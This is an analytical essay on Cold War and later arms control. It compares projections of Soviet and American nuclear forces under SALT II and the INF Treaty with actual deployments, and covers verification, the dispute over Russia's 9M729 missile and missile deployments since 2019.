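This kind of defence would also change which weapons an attacker adds. An interceptor that hits a missile while its engines are still burning destroys all its warheads before they are released, so putting more warheads on each missile no longer helps. It would be cheaper to build more missiles and launch them together, or to rely on submarines, bombers and cruise missiles. The budget office expects that Russia and China could overwhelm such a system with their existing forces, but that they might add missiles anyway to be sure.

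## The SALT II Treaty

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. The treaty never entered into force, but both governments kept to most of its limits until 1986, when the Reagan administration abandoned them. Around that time, American analysts estimated how many warheads the Soviet Union would deploy with and without the limits. Both estimates can be compared with the actual Soviet force of 1990.

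### Ceilings within ceilings

SALT II set the same limits for both countries. Unlike the Interim Agreement, it counted heavy bombers and limited MIRVs. Each larger ceiling covered all the weapons under the next smaller one, plus another kind.

| Ceiling | What it covered |
|---|---|
| 820 | launchers for MIRVed ICBMs |
| 1,200 | the above, plus launchers for MIRVed SLBMs |
| 1,320 | the above, plus heavy bombers with cruise missiles of more than 600 km range |
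| 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | the above, plus single-warhead missiles and all other heavy bombers |

The Federation of American Scientists called this arrangement "freedom to mix". A country with 820 MIRVed ICBMs could also have 380 MIRVed SLBMs and 120 bombers with cruise missiles. If it wanted more MIRVed SLBMs, it had to give up some of those ICBMs. The treaty also kept the limit of 308 on Soviet heavy missiles and the ban on new fixed launchers.

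The treaty also limited the number of warheads on each missile. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested on that type, so the limit was ten for the Soviet SS-18 and six for the SS-19. Each side could add one new type of ICBM with up to ten warheads, and an SLBM could carry up to 14.

These limits were generous. A country could have deployed 820 ICBMs with ten warheads each and 380 SLBMs with 14 each, or 13,520 warheads on those missiles alone. By the Federation's count, Soviet ballistic missiles carried a total of about 9,200 warheads in 1984.

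### Keeping to an unratified treaty

Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan had called it "fatally flawed", but in May 1982, as president, he promised not to undercut the existing agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed "equal restraint". This became known as the no-undercut policy, and Moscow took the same position.

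International law gave both governments one reason to comply, since by custom a state that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose before ratification. The Federation thought this rule strictly applied only to testing new weapons, because a government can dismantle an extra missile but will still have the knowledge it gained from a flight test.

Self-interest probably mattered more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had testified that the treaty would have only a "nominal" effect on American programmes. The treaty also made Soviet forces easier to predict, which was useful because the Soviet Union had large missile factories and hundreds of old silos that could take MIRVed missiles. Moscow could build nearly everything it had under way within the limits, and without them the United States would have been free to add cruise missiles and submarine warheads.

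The United States first had to give something up under SALT II in 1985. It had 550 MIRVed ICBMs and 31 Poseidon submarines with 16 missiles each, and it was about to send its seventh Trident submarine to sea, each Trident carrying 24 missiles. The new submarine would have brought the total to 1,214 MIRVed missiles, so Reagan retired a Poseidon submarine to stay under the treaty's limit of 1,200.

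Ratification would have required the Soviet Union to reduce its delivery vehicles from about 2,504 to 2,250, the one large cut in the treaty. Because the Senate never voted on the treaty, the Soviet Union stayed at about 2,504 and retired old weapons as new ones arrived. It therefore kept about 250 launchers and bombers that it had agreed to give up, though it would certainly have scrapped the oldest.

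### Why Reagan dropped it

The administration accused Moscow of violating the treaty in two main ways. The Soviet Union was encrypting the radio signals from its test missiles, which made it harder for the Americans to check their characteristics. It was also testing the SS-25, a mobile missile with one warhead, although the treaty permitted only one new type and the Soviets had already used that allowance on the SS-24.

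Moscow said that the SS-25 was a modified SS-13, a missile of the 1960s. The dispute was also about weight. SALT II required a new single-warhead missile to use at least half its payload for the warhead, so that a country could not quickly add more warheads. The Americans said that the SS-25's warhead took up only 40 to 50 percent. The Federation considered this charge technically uncertain and thought only the encryption was a serious concern.

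In the U.S. Senate's *Letter to the President from Senate on Soviet Arms Control Violations* (1985), a group of senators who described themselves as loyal Reagan supporters complained of an expanding pattern of violations and pressed him to respond. The administration had also considered continuing to comply with both SALT agreements. Under that option, described in a White House paper at the Reagan Library, it would rely on new American weapons to correct the balance and exceed the limits later if necessary.

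SALT II expired in December 1985, and by June 1986 Reagan had announced that the United States would no longer be bound by it. American plans were also about to conflict with the treaty's limit on new types of ICBM. The United States wanted a small mobile ICBM, which would have been its second new type after the MX, a missile Carter had backed partly to win support for SALT II.

On 28 November 1986 the Air Force put into service its 131st B-52 equipped to carry cruise missiles. The United States then had 1,190 MIRVed missiles, so the bomber raised the combined total to 1,321, one above the treaty's ceiling.

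### The projections of 1985 and 1986

The House Armed Services Committee asked the Congressional Budget Office what the decision might lead to. The office's report, *Forgoing SALT* (Dombey, 1986), projected the Soviet force with and without "SALT-type constraints". These were the treaty's launcher ceilings, except that the Soviet total was set at 2,504 instead of 2,250 because Moscow observed the higher number.

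Dombey started from about 10,100 Soviet warheads in 1986. With the limits in place, Dombey expected the United States to have 13,700 warheads in 1996 and the Soviet Union to have about 1,600 more, or about 15,300. Without limits, a "robust" expansion would bring the Soviet force to 14,300 by 1990 and 21,100 by 1996. Dombey meant this as an upper bound and called it no more probable than no change at all.

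The higher figure relied on American intelligence forecasts. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s*, a 1985 National Intelligence Estimate issued by the Director of Central Intelligence, put the number of deployed Soviet warheads at over 9,000 and projected over 12,000 by 1990 if the Soviet Union stayed within the SALT II limits. The intelligence agencies wrote that without any limits, the Soviet Union would not necessarily go beyond 12,000 to 13,000, but could reach 16,000 by the mid-1990s if recent trends continued, or 21,000 with a substantially greater effort.

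Subtracting the 15,300 warheads projected under the limits from each of these gives a range of treaty effects.

| Soviet force without limits, mid-1990s | Warheads | Implied treaty effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dombey, robust expansion | 21,100 | 5,800 |
| Intelligence agencies, greater effort | 21,000 | 5,700 |
| Intelligence agencies, recent trends continue | 16,000 | 700 |
| Intelligence agencies, no further expansion | 12,000 to 13,000 | −3,300 to −2,300 |

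Taken literally, the last row means that Soviet forces would have been smaller without the treaty than with it. Differences in counting may explain some of this. Dombey counted only weapons ready for use and left out a fifth of Soviet submarines as under repair, while the agencies counted the warheads on all 2,500 or so launchers and bombers. The agencies' method would add several hundred warheads to the 15,300.

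Dombey also assumed that Moscow would replace its 308 SS-18s with a missile carrying 14 warheads, though the treaty allowed only ten. Limiting the new missile to ten would remove 1,232 warheads from the projection. After both corrections, the projection with limits is still above 14,000 and still higher than the agencies' lowest figure without limits.

The larger difference is in what each figure represents. Dombey's tables for 1996 include exactly 820 MIRVed ICBMs, 1,196 MIRVed missiles in all and 2,504 delivery vehicles, so the projection assumed that the Soviet Union would build almost everything the launcher ceilings allowed. The figure of 12,000 to 13,000 was an estimate of how much Moscow might be content with. If that estimate was right, the ceilings were too high for the treaty to have any effect.

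Even the agencies' own chart was easy to misread. Gershwin (1986), an intelligence official who oversaw the forecasts, circulated the record of a June 1985 Senate hearing in which Senator Dan Quayle noted that by 1994 the chart showed little difference between the Soviet force under SALT II and the force if recent trends continued. Gershwin replied that the SALT II projection assumed limits only until 1990 and expansion after that. With limits through 1994, he said, the gap "could be several thousand warheads, maybe more", but a much larger Soviet expansion was by no means certain.

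The estimated effect on American forces depended on the year. Dombey calculated that the United States could have about 2,000 more warheads in 1990 without the limits, by keeping old Poseidon submarines and converting more B-52s, for only $1.1 billion. By 1996 the difference would shrink to about 500, because the submarines would be wearing out anyway. Matching a Soviet force of 21,100 warheads would have required 867 more MX missiles, at about $27 billion, or 36 more Trident submarines, at about $94 billion.

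### Perle and the Federation

Richard Perle, the Pentagon official responsible for arms control policy, told the House committee in June 1986 that dropping SALT would not affect the size of either side's forces "in any fundamental way". The administration argued that the two forces were already roughly balanced and that the Soviet economy was too weak for a major buildup. Perle was defending a decision he had wanted, but intelligence officials had made a similar point a year earlier. When Senator Carl Levin asked whether SALT II constrained Soviet growth, Robert Gates of the CIA answered that it did only "if the Soviets were in fact planning to grow beyond that", according to the transcript that Gershwin circulated, and he did not think it was clear whether the Soviets had such plans.

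The Federation of American Scientists argued that the treaty was already constraining Moscow. The Soviet Union had almost 700 MIRVed ICBMs in 1980. In 1983 it put 30 SS-19s into old SS-11 silos, which brought the total to 818, two below the treaty's ceiling of 820. It then stopped, although more than 500 SS-11s remained in silos that could have taken new missiles.

Podvig's figures from Soviet files, which the Federation could not have seen in 1984, confirm this. SALT II counted every missile of a MIRVed type, and by that rule Podvig's table gives 788 missiles in 1983 and 818 in each of the next three years. The total stayed two below the limit of 820 for those three years, so the Soviet government was probably paying attention to the limit.

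The Soviet Union deployed 818 ICBMs with multiple warheads, just under the treaty's limit of 820, but this does not prove that it wanted more. With these missiles, it had almost reached the 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads that its planners had chosen several years before SALT II, so the programme would have stopped at about that point without the treaty. Soviet negotiators may also have accepted the limit of 820 because it fitted the plan.

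The overall ceiling on MIRVed missiles did not yet constrain the Soviet Union in 1984. It had 264 MIRVed SLBMs as well as its 818 ICBMs, which left room for 118 more missiles, enough to arm five or six Typhoon submarines. After that, it would have had to retire other MIRVed missiles, some of them fairly new, for each new submarine.

### The forecasts and the forces of 1990

The Soviet Union did not expand its force in the four years after the American decision, and its ICBM total stayed at 1,398. The next table compares the Soviet ICBM force of 1990 with the two projections. The warhead totals are Dombey's figures for each missile type multiplied by the number of warheads per missile.

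| Soviet ICBMs in 1990 | Dombey, with limits | Dombey, robust expansion | Actual force (Podvig) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ICBMs | 1,342 | 1,465 | 1,398 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 943 | 744 |
| ICBM warheads | about 8,070 | about 9,110 | about 6,300 to 6,460 |

The Federation's forecast was much further off. It had warned that without SALT the Soviet Union could have as many as 11,000 ICBM warheads by 1990, though it described its projections as high-end.

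Total warheads hardly changed either. In 1988, two years after the United States broke the ceiling, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Late 1990s* put the Soviet force at about 10,000 weapons. That was far below the 14,300 in Dombey's robust expansion, and the Soviet Union was not on course to reach the 12,000 that the agencies had expected by 1990 even with limits. American deployed warheads fell from 12,386 at the end of 1986 to somewhat over 10,000 in 1991, though those figures come from different series.

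Perle was therefore right that no surge would follow. But the projections cannot show how much the treaty had mattered. Dombey's projection for 1990 with limits was too high by more than 1,600 ICBM warheads, which exceeds the difference of about 1,000 between that projection and the one without limits.

The American withdrawal also did not remove all constraints, because the Soviet Union announced in December 1986 that it would stay within the treaty's limits for the time being. The force counts that the two governments exchanged in September 1990 for the START negotiations make it possible to check whether it did.

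| September 1990 | SALT II ceiling | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 744 | 550 |
| All MIRVed ballistic missiles | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,222 |
| All delivery vehicles | 2,250 (Moscow observed 2,504) | 2,500 | 2,246 |

START counted weapons somewhat differently from SALT, so the exact match at 1,200 may be partly luck. But as the Soviet Union added MIRVed missiles at sea during these years, it removed others on land. By Podvig's count, the number of SS-17s with four warheads fell from 140 in 1986 to 37 in 1990. One would expect this if the Soviet Union was still observing the 1,200 ceiling.

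If Moscow would otherwise have kept all 103 of those SS-17s, the ceiling removed about 400 warheads. The number could be lower, because the SS-17 was the least capable of the three MIRVed missiles and Moscow might have retired it anyway. The treaty's launcher ceilings may have had a small effect on Soviet forces even after Washington abandoned them.

The American figures support Perle's other claim, that American forces would not change much. Nearly four years after leaving the treaty, the United States was only 22 missiles over the ceiling of 1,200 and had fewer delivery vehicles than the treaty allowed. The main growth was in bombers with cruise missiles.

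### Gorbachev, the economy and START

The Soviet Union was free of the SALT II limits after 1986, but several other things were changing at the same time, and most of them discouraged a buildup. Comparing Soviet behavior before and after 1986 is therefore not a clean test of the limits' effect.

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and wanted better relations with the West. Rushing to exceed SALT II's limits would have undermined his criticism of the Americans for doing so. By 1988 Soviet leaders were debating "reasonable sufficiency", the idea that the country needed only enough weapons for its defence.

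The Director of Central Intelligence's 1988 estimate is evidence against giving Gorbachev too much credit for the first two years. The agencies found no changes in what the Soviet Union bought and deployed that clearly reflected new ideas or tighter budgets. They also thought economic reform would not affect strategic weapons much before the mid-1990s, because Moscow had already spent so much on missile factories that it could not easily turn to civilian use. But they allowed that Gorbachev might slow purchases or replace old weapons with fewer new ones, which would look the same from outside as obeying a ceiling.

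Economic difficulty is a plausible reason that Soviet forces stayed level in the late 1980s. In 1985 the agencies had projected that spending on strategic forces would grow by 5 to 7 percent a year while the whole economy grew by about 2 percent, and they saw no sign that Moscow would give up important programmes. The CIA's 1989 review acknowledged that forecasters had given economic difficulty little weight and that it had now become important. If this was the reason, Soviet forces would have stayed level even without SALT II.

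The START talks are the hardest of these causes to control for. In Reykjavik in October 1986, a few weeks before the Air Force deployed its 131st cruise-missile bomber, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in outline to limit each side to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles. A Soviet planner who added hundreds of missiles after that would have expected to destroy them within a few years. In 1988 the agencies estimated that a Soviet force counted as 6,000 warheads under START would contain about 8,000, because the counting rules for bombers were lenient. That was still 2,000 fewer than the Soviet Union had at the time.

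The talks could also have encouraged a buildup. The Federation had predicted that Moscow might build more weapons to gain leverage and draw the Americans back to negotiations. That motive weakened once negotiations were making progress. From 1986, the Soviet Union was keeping to one set of limits by choice and expected another that would be much lower. Its restraint shows that leaving SALT II did little harm in those conditions, but not what Moscow would have done in 1980 without a treaty, Gorbachev or the prospect of START.

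### What the limits on warheads per missile may have prevented

The treaty also capped the number of warheads each type of missile could carry, and the effect of this cap needs a separate estimate. The launcher ceilings could not stop a country from dividing a missile's payload among more, smaller warheads, and Soviet missiles had enough payload capacity to carry more warheads than they did.

If the SS-18s and SS-19s deployed in 1985 had carried the 38 and 18 warheads that Soviet designers once considered, they would have held about 12,100 more warheads, for a total of over three times their actual load. That increase is the most the treaty's cap on warheads per missile could have prevented on those missiles, and the number it did prevent is almost certainly much lower. Podvig calls the cap one successful case of arms control, but Moscow might have dropped such designs anyway.

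The Soviet Union had good technical reasons not to put as many warheads on its missiles as they could carry. The more warheads a missile carries, the smaller each one has to be, and Soviet missiles were not accurate enough to destroy American silos with small warheads. The Federation reported that Pentagon analysts thought an SS-18 could carry 25 to 40 warheads, but it expected the Soviet Union to stop at about 14, so that each would still be powerful enough to destroy a silo, and to put eight on the SS-19. On the missiles deployed in 1985, those loads would have added 1,112 warheads to the SS-18s and 720 to the SS-19s, about 1,800 in all.

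The SS-19 figure is better supported. According to the Federation, Soviet negotiators tried and failed to keep the right to put eight warheads on that missile. Negotiators sometimes ask for things only to trade them away, but a government is more likely to have wanted an option it argued for than one its engineers merely sketched.

The SS-18's later history suggests otherwise. In 1988, after the treaty had expired and the Americans had left it, Moscow began deploying a new version that also carried ten warheads, not the 14 Dombey had assumed. But the Soviet Union had started work on the missile in 1983, when it was still observing the cap, and by 1988 START negotiators were about to count warheads directly. Ten may have been the number the military wanted, or successive negotiations may have kept it there.

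At the time, American officials were less sure that Moscow was respecting the cap. When Levin asked in 1985 whether the Soviet Union had kept to ten warheads, Gershwin declined to answer in public. He said that Moscow could not put 30 warheads on a heavy missile undetected and agreed that a real limit of ten was "clearly to our advantage". In secret, most of the agencies believed that some Soviet missiles carried more warheads than the Soviet Union had ever tested on them. The Soviet files list ten warheads for the standard SS-18 of the 1980s, so the suspicion seems to have been wrong for that missile at least.

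The cap therefore probably had a larger effect than the launcher ceilings. It may have kept several hundred warheads off the SS-19 and perhaps another thousand off the SS-18, while the ceiling of 1,200 launchers may have removed about 400. The cap was also easier to comply with, because neither side had to destroy anything.

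## The INF Treaty

Both SALT agreements set ceilings close to the forces the two governments already had or planned. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Washington on 8 December 1987, instead required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or conventional, and never to have any again. By May 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet.

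Because the actual force was zero, the treaty's effect equals the number of these missiles each side would have kept or built without it, for as long as it would have kept them.

### What the two countries destroyed

The two governments exchanged lists of every missile, launcher and base they had on 1 November 1987. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, just under half of the missiles were deployed and the rest were in storage. The table shows what they destroyed, by type.

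| Missile | Destroyed | Warheads on each | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | 654 | 3 | 1,962 |
| SS-4 and SS-5 | 155 | 1 | 155 |
| SS-12 | 718 | 1 | 718 |
| SS-23 | 239 | 1 | 239 |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile (tested, never deployed) | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| **Soviet total** | **1,846** | | **3,154** |
| Pershing II | 234 | 1 | 234 |
| Ground-launched cruise missile | 443 | 1 | 443 |
| Pershing IA | 169 | 1 | 169 |
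| **US total** | **846** | | **846** |

If every missile covered by the treaty had a full set of warheads, the total was about 4,000, or 6 percent of the roughly 63,000 warheads in the American and Soviet stockpiles in 1986. That was just under 8 percent of the Soviet stockpile and under 4 percent of the American one. Many stored missiles probably had no warheads of their own, and the warheads for deployed missiles alone made up only about 3 percent of the combined stockpiles.

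Like the other agreements, the treaty left the warheads intact. Crews removed the warhead and guidance system before destroying a missile, and Richter notes that the treaty had no rules for counting, checking or dismantling the warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that both sides could adapt the warheads for weapons the treaty did not cover. The United States rebuilt Pershing II warheads as bombs for aircraft.

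Verification went much further than under SALT, which had relied mainly on satellites. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty [INF Treaty]* sets out the inspection rules. Inspectors first compared the lists with what they found at the bases, then watched as crews burned, crushed or blew up the missiles. For 13 years each side could also make short-notice visits, 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10, for a total of 185. The visiting team named the site only after landing, and the hosts had nine hours to get the team there.

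American inspectors also kept a permanent watch at the gates of the Votkinsk factory, which had made the SS-20. It now made the SS-25 (Topol), a long-range missile with a very similar stage, so an SS-20 might have left the factory disguised as one. A complete ban made such checks simpler than a ceiling would have, because any banned missile an inspector found was a violation, regardless of how many others there were.

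The inspectors could confirm the destruction of every missile on the Soviet list, but they could not prove that the list was complete. The treaty also left out missiles that belonged to allies. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had missiles of the banned Soviet types. These countries or their successors chose to destroy them between 1991 and 2002.

### Would Moscow have kept the SS-20?

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 in March 1976, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Euromissile Showdown* (2020). It replaced single-warhead missiles that were slow to launch. The SS-20 carried three accurate warheads up to 5,000 kilometres and moved by road, which made it hard to find and destroy.

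In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton trace the decision mainly to the arms industry. Vitalii Kataev, the party official whose papers Podvig used, told American interviewers that a few officials in charge of defence and the arms industry made the choice without expert advice, under pressure from missile designers and factories.

Some of the missiles that the INF Treaty removed may have been substitutes for missiles that SALT had discouraged. The SS-20 used two of the three stages of the Temp-2S, the mobile ICBM that Moscow gave up in the SALT II talks. The SS-20's range of 5,000 kilometres was just short of the 5,500 at which SALT II began to count a land-based missile as an ICBM.

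The Federation of American Scientists' *RT-21M* reports that the Soviet Union deployed 441 launch complexes for the SS-20 between 1978 and 1986, an average of 49 a year. Just before the treaty's reductions, the force had 405 missiles on launchers. The two simplest baselines for the end of 1991 are far apart:

| Assumption | SS-20 launchers, end of 1991 | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment continues at 49 a year after 1986 | 686 | 2,058 |
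| Force stays at its level before the treaty | 405 | 1,215 |
| Treaty (actual) | 0 | 0 |

The lower figure is better because the buildup had stopped before the signing. However, that figure leaves out reload missiles, which could have mattered in a long war because the Soviet Union had about 250 more SS-20s than deployed launchers.

Soviet negotiating positions suggest that the force would not have shrunk much in the short term without an agreement. In late 1985 Moscow was still asking to keep as many SS-20 warheads as the United States, Britain and France had on their missiles and aircraft combined. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to remove the missiles from Europe but let each side keep 100 warheads on missiles elsewhere. Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban only in July 1987.

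The SS-20s in Asia are the strongest evidence that the INF Treaty eliminated missiles that would otherwise have remained. Richter counts 162 that threatened China, with 486 warheads. The United States had no missiles of this kind in Asia to trade for them, and China offered nothing, so Moscow would probably have kept them without a global treaty.

The baseline is much lower after 1991. The Soviet Union broke up, and six of the new states, including Ukraine and Belarus, had former INF sites. Russia was also too poor to maintain its long-range missiles, let alone hundreds of shorter-range ones. Some SS-20s might have lasted into the 2000s, but the treaty probably had most of its effect on this missile within a few years of 1988.

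### NATO's 572 missiles

In December 1979 NATO ministers agreed to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe from the end of 1983. In the same decision they offered to negotiate with Moscow over such missiles, which is why it is known as the dual-track decision.

By November 1987 the United States had 309 cruise missiles and 120 Pershing IIs in Europe, with 12 of the Pershings held in reserve. Almost three-quarters of the planned deployment was complete. The Netherlands was due to receive 48 cruise missiles but had none yet.

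If the treaty had failed and the allies had kept to the plan, the United States would have had 572 missiles in place by about 1990. They would probably not have stayed long, because in 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew the remaining American ground-launched nuclear weapons from Europe without a treaty. The treaty therefore reduced American forces by up to 572 warheads for perhaps two or three years.

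This baseline assumes that NATO would have deployed the missiles even if it had not offered talks, as General Bernard Rogers, NATO's military commander until 1987, believed. In an article attacking the treaty, he wrote that NATO told its voters the missiles were a way to get rid of the SS-20s, but that commanders had wanted them in any case. Britain was retiring its Vulcan bombers, which left only American F-111s in England with any chance of reaching Soviet territory. The CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), a file used to prepare the agency's director for a Senate hearing, reprints the article.

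The order of events supports Rogers's account. NATO's nuclear planners asked for a study of new missiles in late 1977, more than a year before the alliance set up a group to consider arms control. Rogers was defending weapons he had spent years trying to deploy, but his account also reflected badly on him, since he was admitting that NATO had misled its own voters.

Getting the missiles into Europe took more than a military case, because five governments had to accept them on their soil while large crowds protested. Rogers himself wrote that some allied leaders wanted to calm the protests, and that this was why Reagan offered in 1981 to cancel the American missiles if Moscow scrapped its own. He added that no one expected Moscow to accept. A government that had refused to negotiate would have found the missiles much harder to justify.

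The two kinds of missile probably need different baselines. The Pershing II replaced the Pershing IA, which the US Army already had in West Germany, so the US might well have deployed all 108 without any talks. The 464 cruise missiles were a new kind of weapon, mostly in countries that had no comparable American missile, and their deployment probably depended on the offer of negotiations.

If the United States would have deployed only about 108 missiles without the talks, then negotiating helped add up to 309 cruise missiles between 1983 and 1987, which the treaty then eliminated. In that case, the treaty and the talks together removed about 108 American missiles compared with a world where the talks never began. Compared with a world where the talks began and then collapsed, they removed all 572. The right comparison depends on whether one is judging the treaty or the whole policy that led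 to it, so no document can settle it.

The newly deployed American missiles helped produce the treaty. Evans (2021), in *Strategic Arms Control Beyond New START*, argues that they gave Washington the leverage to win major Soviet concessions. But the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when the first missiles arrived, and there were no INF talks in 1984. Moscow returned in early 1985 and made its large concessions under Gorbachev.

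### Other ways to reach the same targets

The INF Treaty covered only ground-launched missiles, which left both sides plenty of room to substitute other weapons. Each side kept a version of a banned missile at sea.

The American ground-launched cruise missile was a Tomahawk, and the US Navy had nuclear Tomahawks on its ships and submarines. The Soviet SSC-X-4 was the land version of a naval cruise missile, the SS-N-21. In December 1988 the Director of Central Intelligence reported that the Soviet Union had launched a second submarine converted to carry up to 40 SS-N-21s. Together the two submarines could carry up to 80, the same as the number of SSC-X-4s destroyed under the treaty.

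In the same estimate, the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have about 80 Bear H bombers with long-range cruise missiles and, by the late 1990s, 80 to 120 of a new bomber, the Blackjack. Either bomber could attack any target in Europe. So could the roughly 10,000 warheads on Soviet long-range forces, since missiles that can reach the United States can also reach Europe.

Moscow could have substituted other weapons, but Soviet long-range forces did not grow to replace the missiles it gave up. The number of mobile SS-25s rose as the SS-20s disappeared, and the treaty allowed the Soviet Union to convert old SS-20 bases for them, but Moscow was retiring older ICBMs at the same rate. The United States and its allies planned a new air-launched nuclear missile for Europe, which Bush cancelled in 1991. With the Cold War ending, neither side had time or much reason to make up for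 the missiles it had lost.

The Pershing II was harder to replace. Rogers wrote that it could hit important targets on Soviet soil with great accuracy within 13 minutes of launch, and that air defences could not stop it. A cruise missile would have needed hours, and the submarine missiles of the time were less accurate. American specialists thought the Pershing II could not reach Moscow from West Germany, but Soviet leaders never believed them. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple". The treaty removed this threat, although the Pershing II made up less than 2 percent of the American strategic and INF warheads that Soviet leaders faced.

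### China's missiles

China never joined the treaty and built up the kinds of missiles it banned. In its annual reports on the Chinese military, the Pentagon estimated that China had roughly 100 ballistic missiles with ranges of 1,000 to 5,500 kilometres in 2010 and about 1,800 in 2024, along with some 400 ground-launched cruise missiles. The United States had neither type until after 2019, and Russia had only the cruise missile that Washington said violated the treaty.

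For several reasons, this comparison greatly overstates the treaty's effect, putting it at well over a thousand missiles for each party.

China needed these missiles more than the United States did. Its likely wars are close to home, over Taiwan or against American bases in Japan and Guam, and for years it had few modern bombers or ships that could carry out such strikes. The US Navy had several thousand conventional Tomahawks at sea, so the United States could still hit targets at these ranges under the treaty. Because the two countries had different alternatives, what one built is not a good guide to what the other would have built.

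China's missile growth also came too late to support conclusions about the 1980s. China had only a few dozen missiles of these ranges when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty, and most of its growth came more than 20 years later. By then it was far richer, and missile technology had improved enough to make conventional warheads useful against runways and ships.

Most of the Chinese missiles are also conventional. As the United States was leaving the treaty, the White House said that China had more than 1,000 INF-range missiles, several times the number of warheads in its nuclear stockpile. The comparison therefore has little bearing on how many nuclear warheads the treaty kept out of service.

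It is more useful for Russia, which shares a border of over 4,000 kilometres with China and had given up the weapons China was building.

### Russia's disputed missile

Russian officials complained about this openly from the middle of the 2000s. Eric Edelman, a senior Pentagon official at the time, described the exchanges in a 2021 paper for CSBA, a Washington think tank. In 2005 the defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, protested to his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, who joked that the United States would leave the treaty if Russia left first. Two years later Ivanov told Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to put intermediate-range missiles in its south and east to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Gates replied, "You are on your own."

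Moscow and Washington then tried to open the treaty to every country through the United Nations, but no other country would sign. According to Edelman, Russia apparently decided in about 2008 to develop missiles that the treaty banned.

The dispute centred on the 9M729, a cruise missile fired from a road vehicle. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* tracks the American accusations, which the State Department made in every annual compliance report from 2014 to 2018. Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, just short of what the treaty banned. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty, notably with missile-defence launchers in Romania that it said could fire Tomahawks.

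American officials said that Russia had begun deploying the 9M729 by 2017 and had nearly 100 by early 2019. They never published the test data behind their claim about its range. Later evidence supports the claim. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the missile at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left on 2 August. By Edelman's account, it made no sense to stay in a treaty that bound only two countries when one of them was breaking it. The Pentagon also wanted conventional missiles of these ranges in Asia.

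Russia's conduct is good evidence that the ban had become a binding limit. Russia had little reason to build a banned missile in secret, deny it for years and risk the treaty unless it wanted the weapon. It already had ships, submarines and aircraft that could legally carry similar missiles, so the ground-launched version must have offered something more. Launch trucks are much cheaper than ships, and Russia can spread them across its whole territory.

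A bipartisan American commission concluded in 2023 that Russia had violated or failed to comply with nearly every major arms control agreement with the United States over the previous 20 years (quoted in National Institute for Public Policy 2026). If Russia broke most agreements, breaking this one is weaker evidence of how much it wanted the missile. But Ivanov had asked for a way out of the treaty years before the violations. He said other countries' missile arsenals were growing, which was true.

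The ban probably held Russia back even while Russia was breaking it. Russia decided to build the missile in about 2008 but took some nine years to field it, and then only in small numbers. If it had been free to build openly, it would have had more of them sooner.

### Deployments since 2019

Both countries acted after the treaty ended, but at very different speeds. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile on 18 August 2019, 16 days after the withdrawal. It could do so quickly because the missile and the launcher already existed. The missile was a Tomahawk, fired from the same family of launcher that Russia had complained about in Romania, which gave the Russian complaint some support.

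Deployment took much longer. The US Army first sent its Typhon launcher abroad in April 2024, to the Philippines, and took it to Japan for an exercise in September 2025. Typhon is truck-mounted and fires Tomahawks and another naval missile, and each battery carries 16 missiles ready to fire. In July 2024 the American and German governments announced that temporary deployments of American missiles of this kind to Germany would begin in 2026. All of these American weapons are conventional.

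Russia offered in 2019 not to deploy banned missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. In November 2024 it fired a new ballistic missile with several warheads, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said that Russia had based it on the RS-26. In testing the RS-26, Russia had taken advantage of an INF Treaty rule that counted a ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in tests. Russia flew the RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres in 2012, enough to classify it as an ICBM, and then tested it repeatedly at about 2,000.

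Russia dropped its offer in August 2025, according to PBS's *With only one nuclear arms pact left between the U.S. and Russia*. By then Vladimir Putin had promised Oreshniks to Belarus, and at the end of December 2025 the Russian defence ministry announced that the missile was in service there. In January 2026 Russia fired another Oreshnik at western Ukraine.

If the treaty had been constraining forces, they should have grown once it ended, and they did. But this is limited evidence. The United States had no reason to want these missiles in the 1990s and early 2000s, and the Army's interest came mostly from China's buildup in the 2010s. So the treaty probably didn't constrain the United States until its last few years. Russia's war in Ukraine would have increased its demand for missiles of every range with or without the treaty.

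The number of nuclear warheads has barely changed as a result. The Oreshnik and the 9M729 can probably carry nuclear warheads, but Russia already had thousands of short-range nuclear weapons for other missiles and aircraft. In its later years, the INF Treaty delayed a few dozen U.S. conventional launchers.

### Success or symbol

Critics can make a good case that the treaty removed weapons neither side needed, after their politics had already changed. That would fit Woolf's view of the treaties in general. Soviet military thinking had changed. Savranskaya and Blanton describe studies by General Staff researchers in 1968 and 1972, which found that a nuclear war in Europe would wreck the Soviet offensive. Official plans assumed an advance of 150 kilometres a day, but the researchers concluded that troops crossing radioactive ground could not manage even 50 and that most of them would die of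 radiation.

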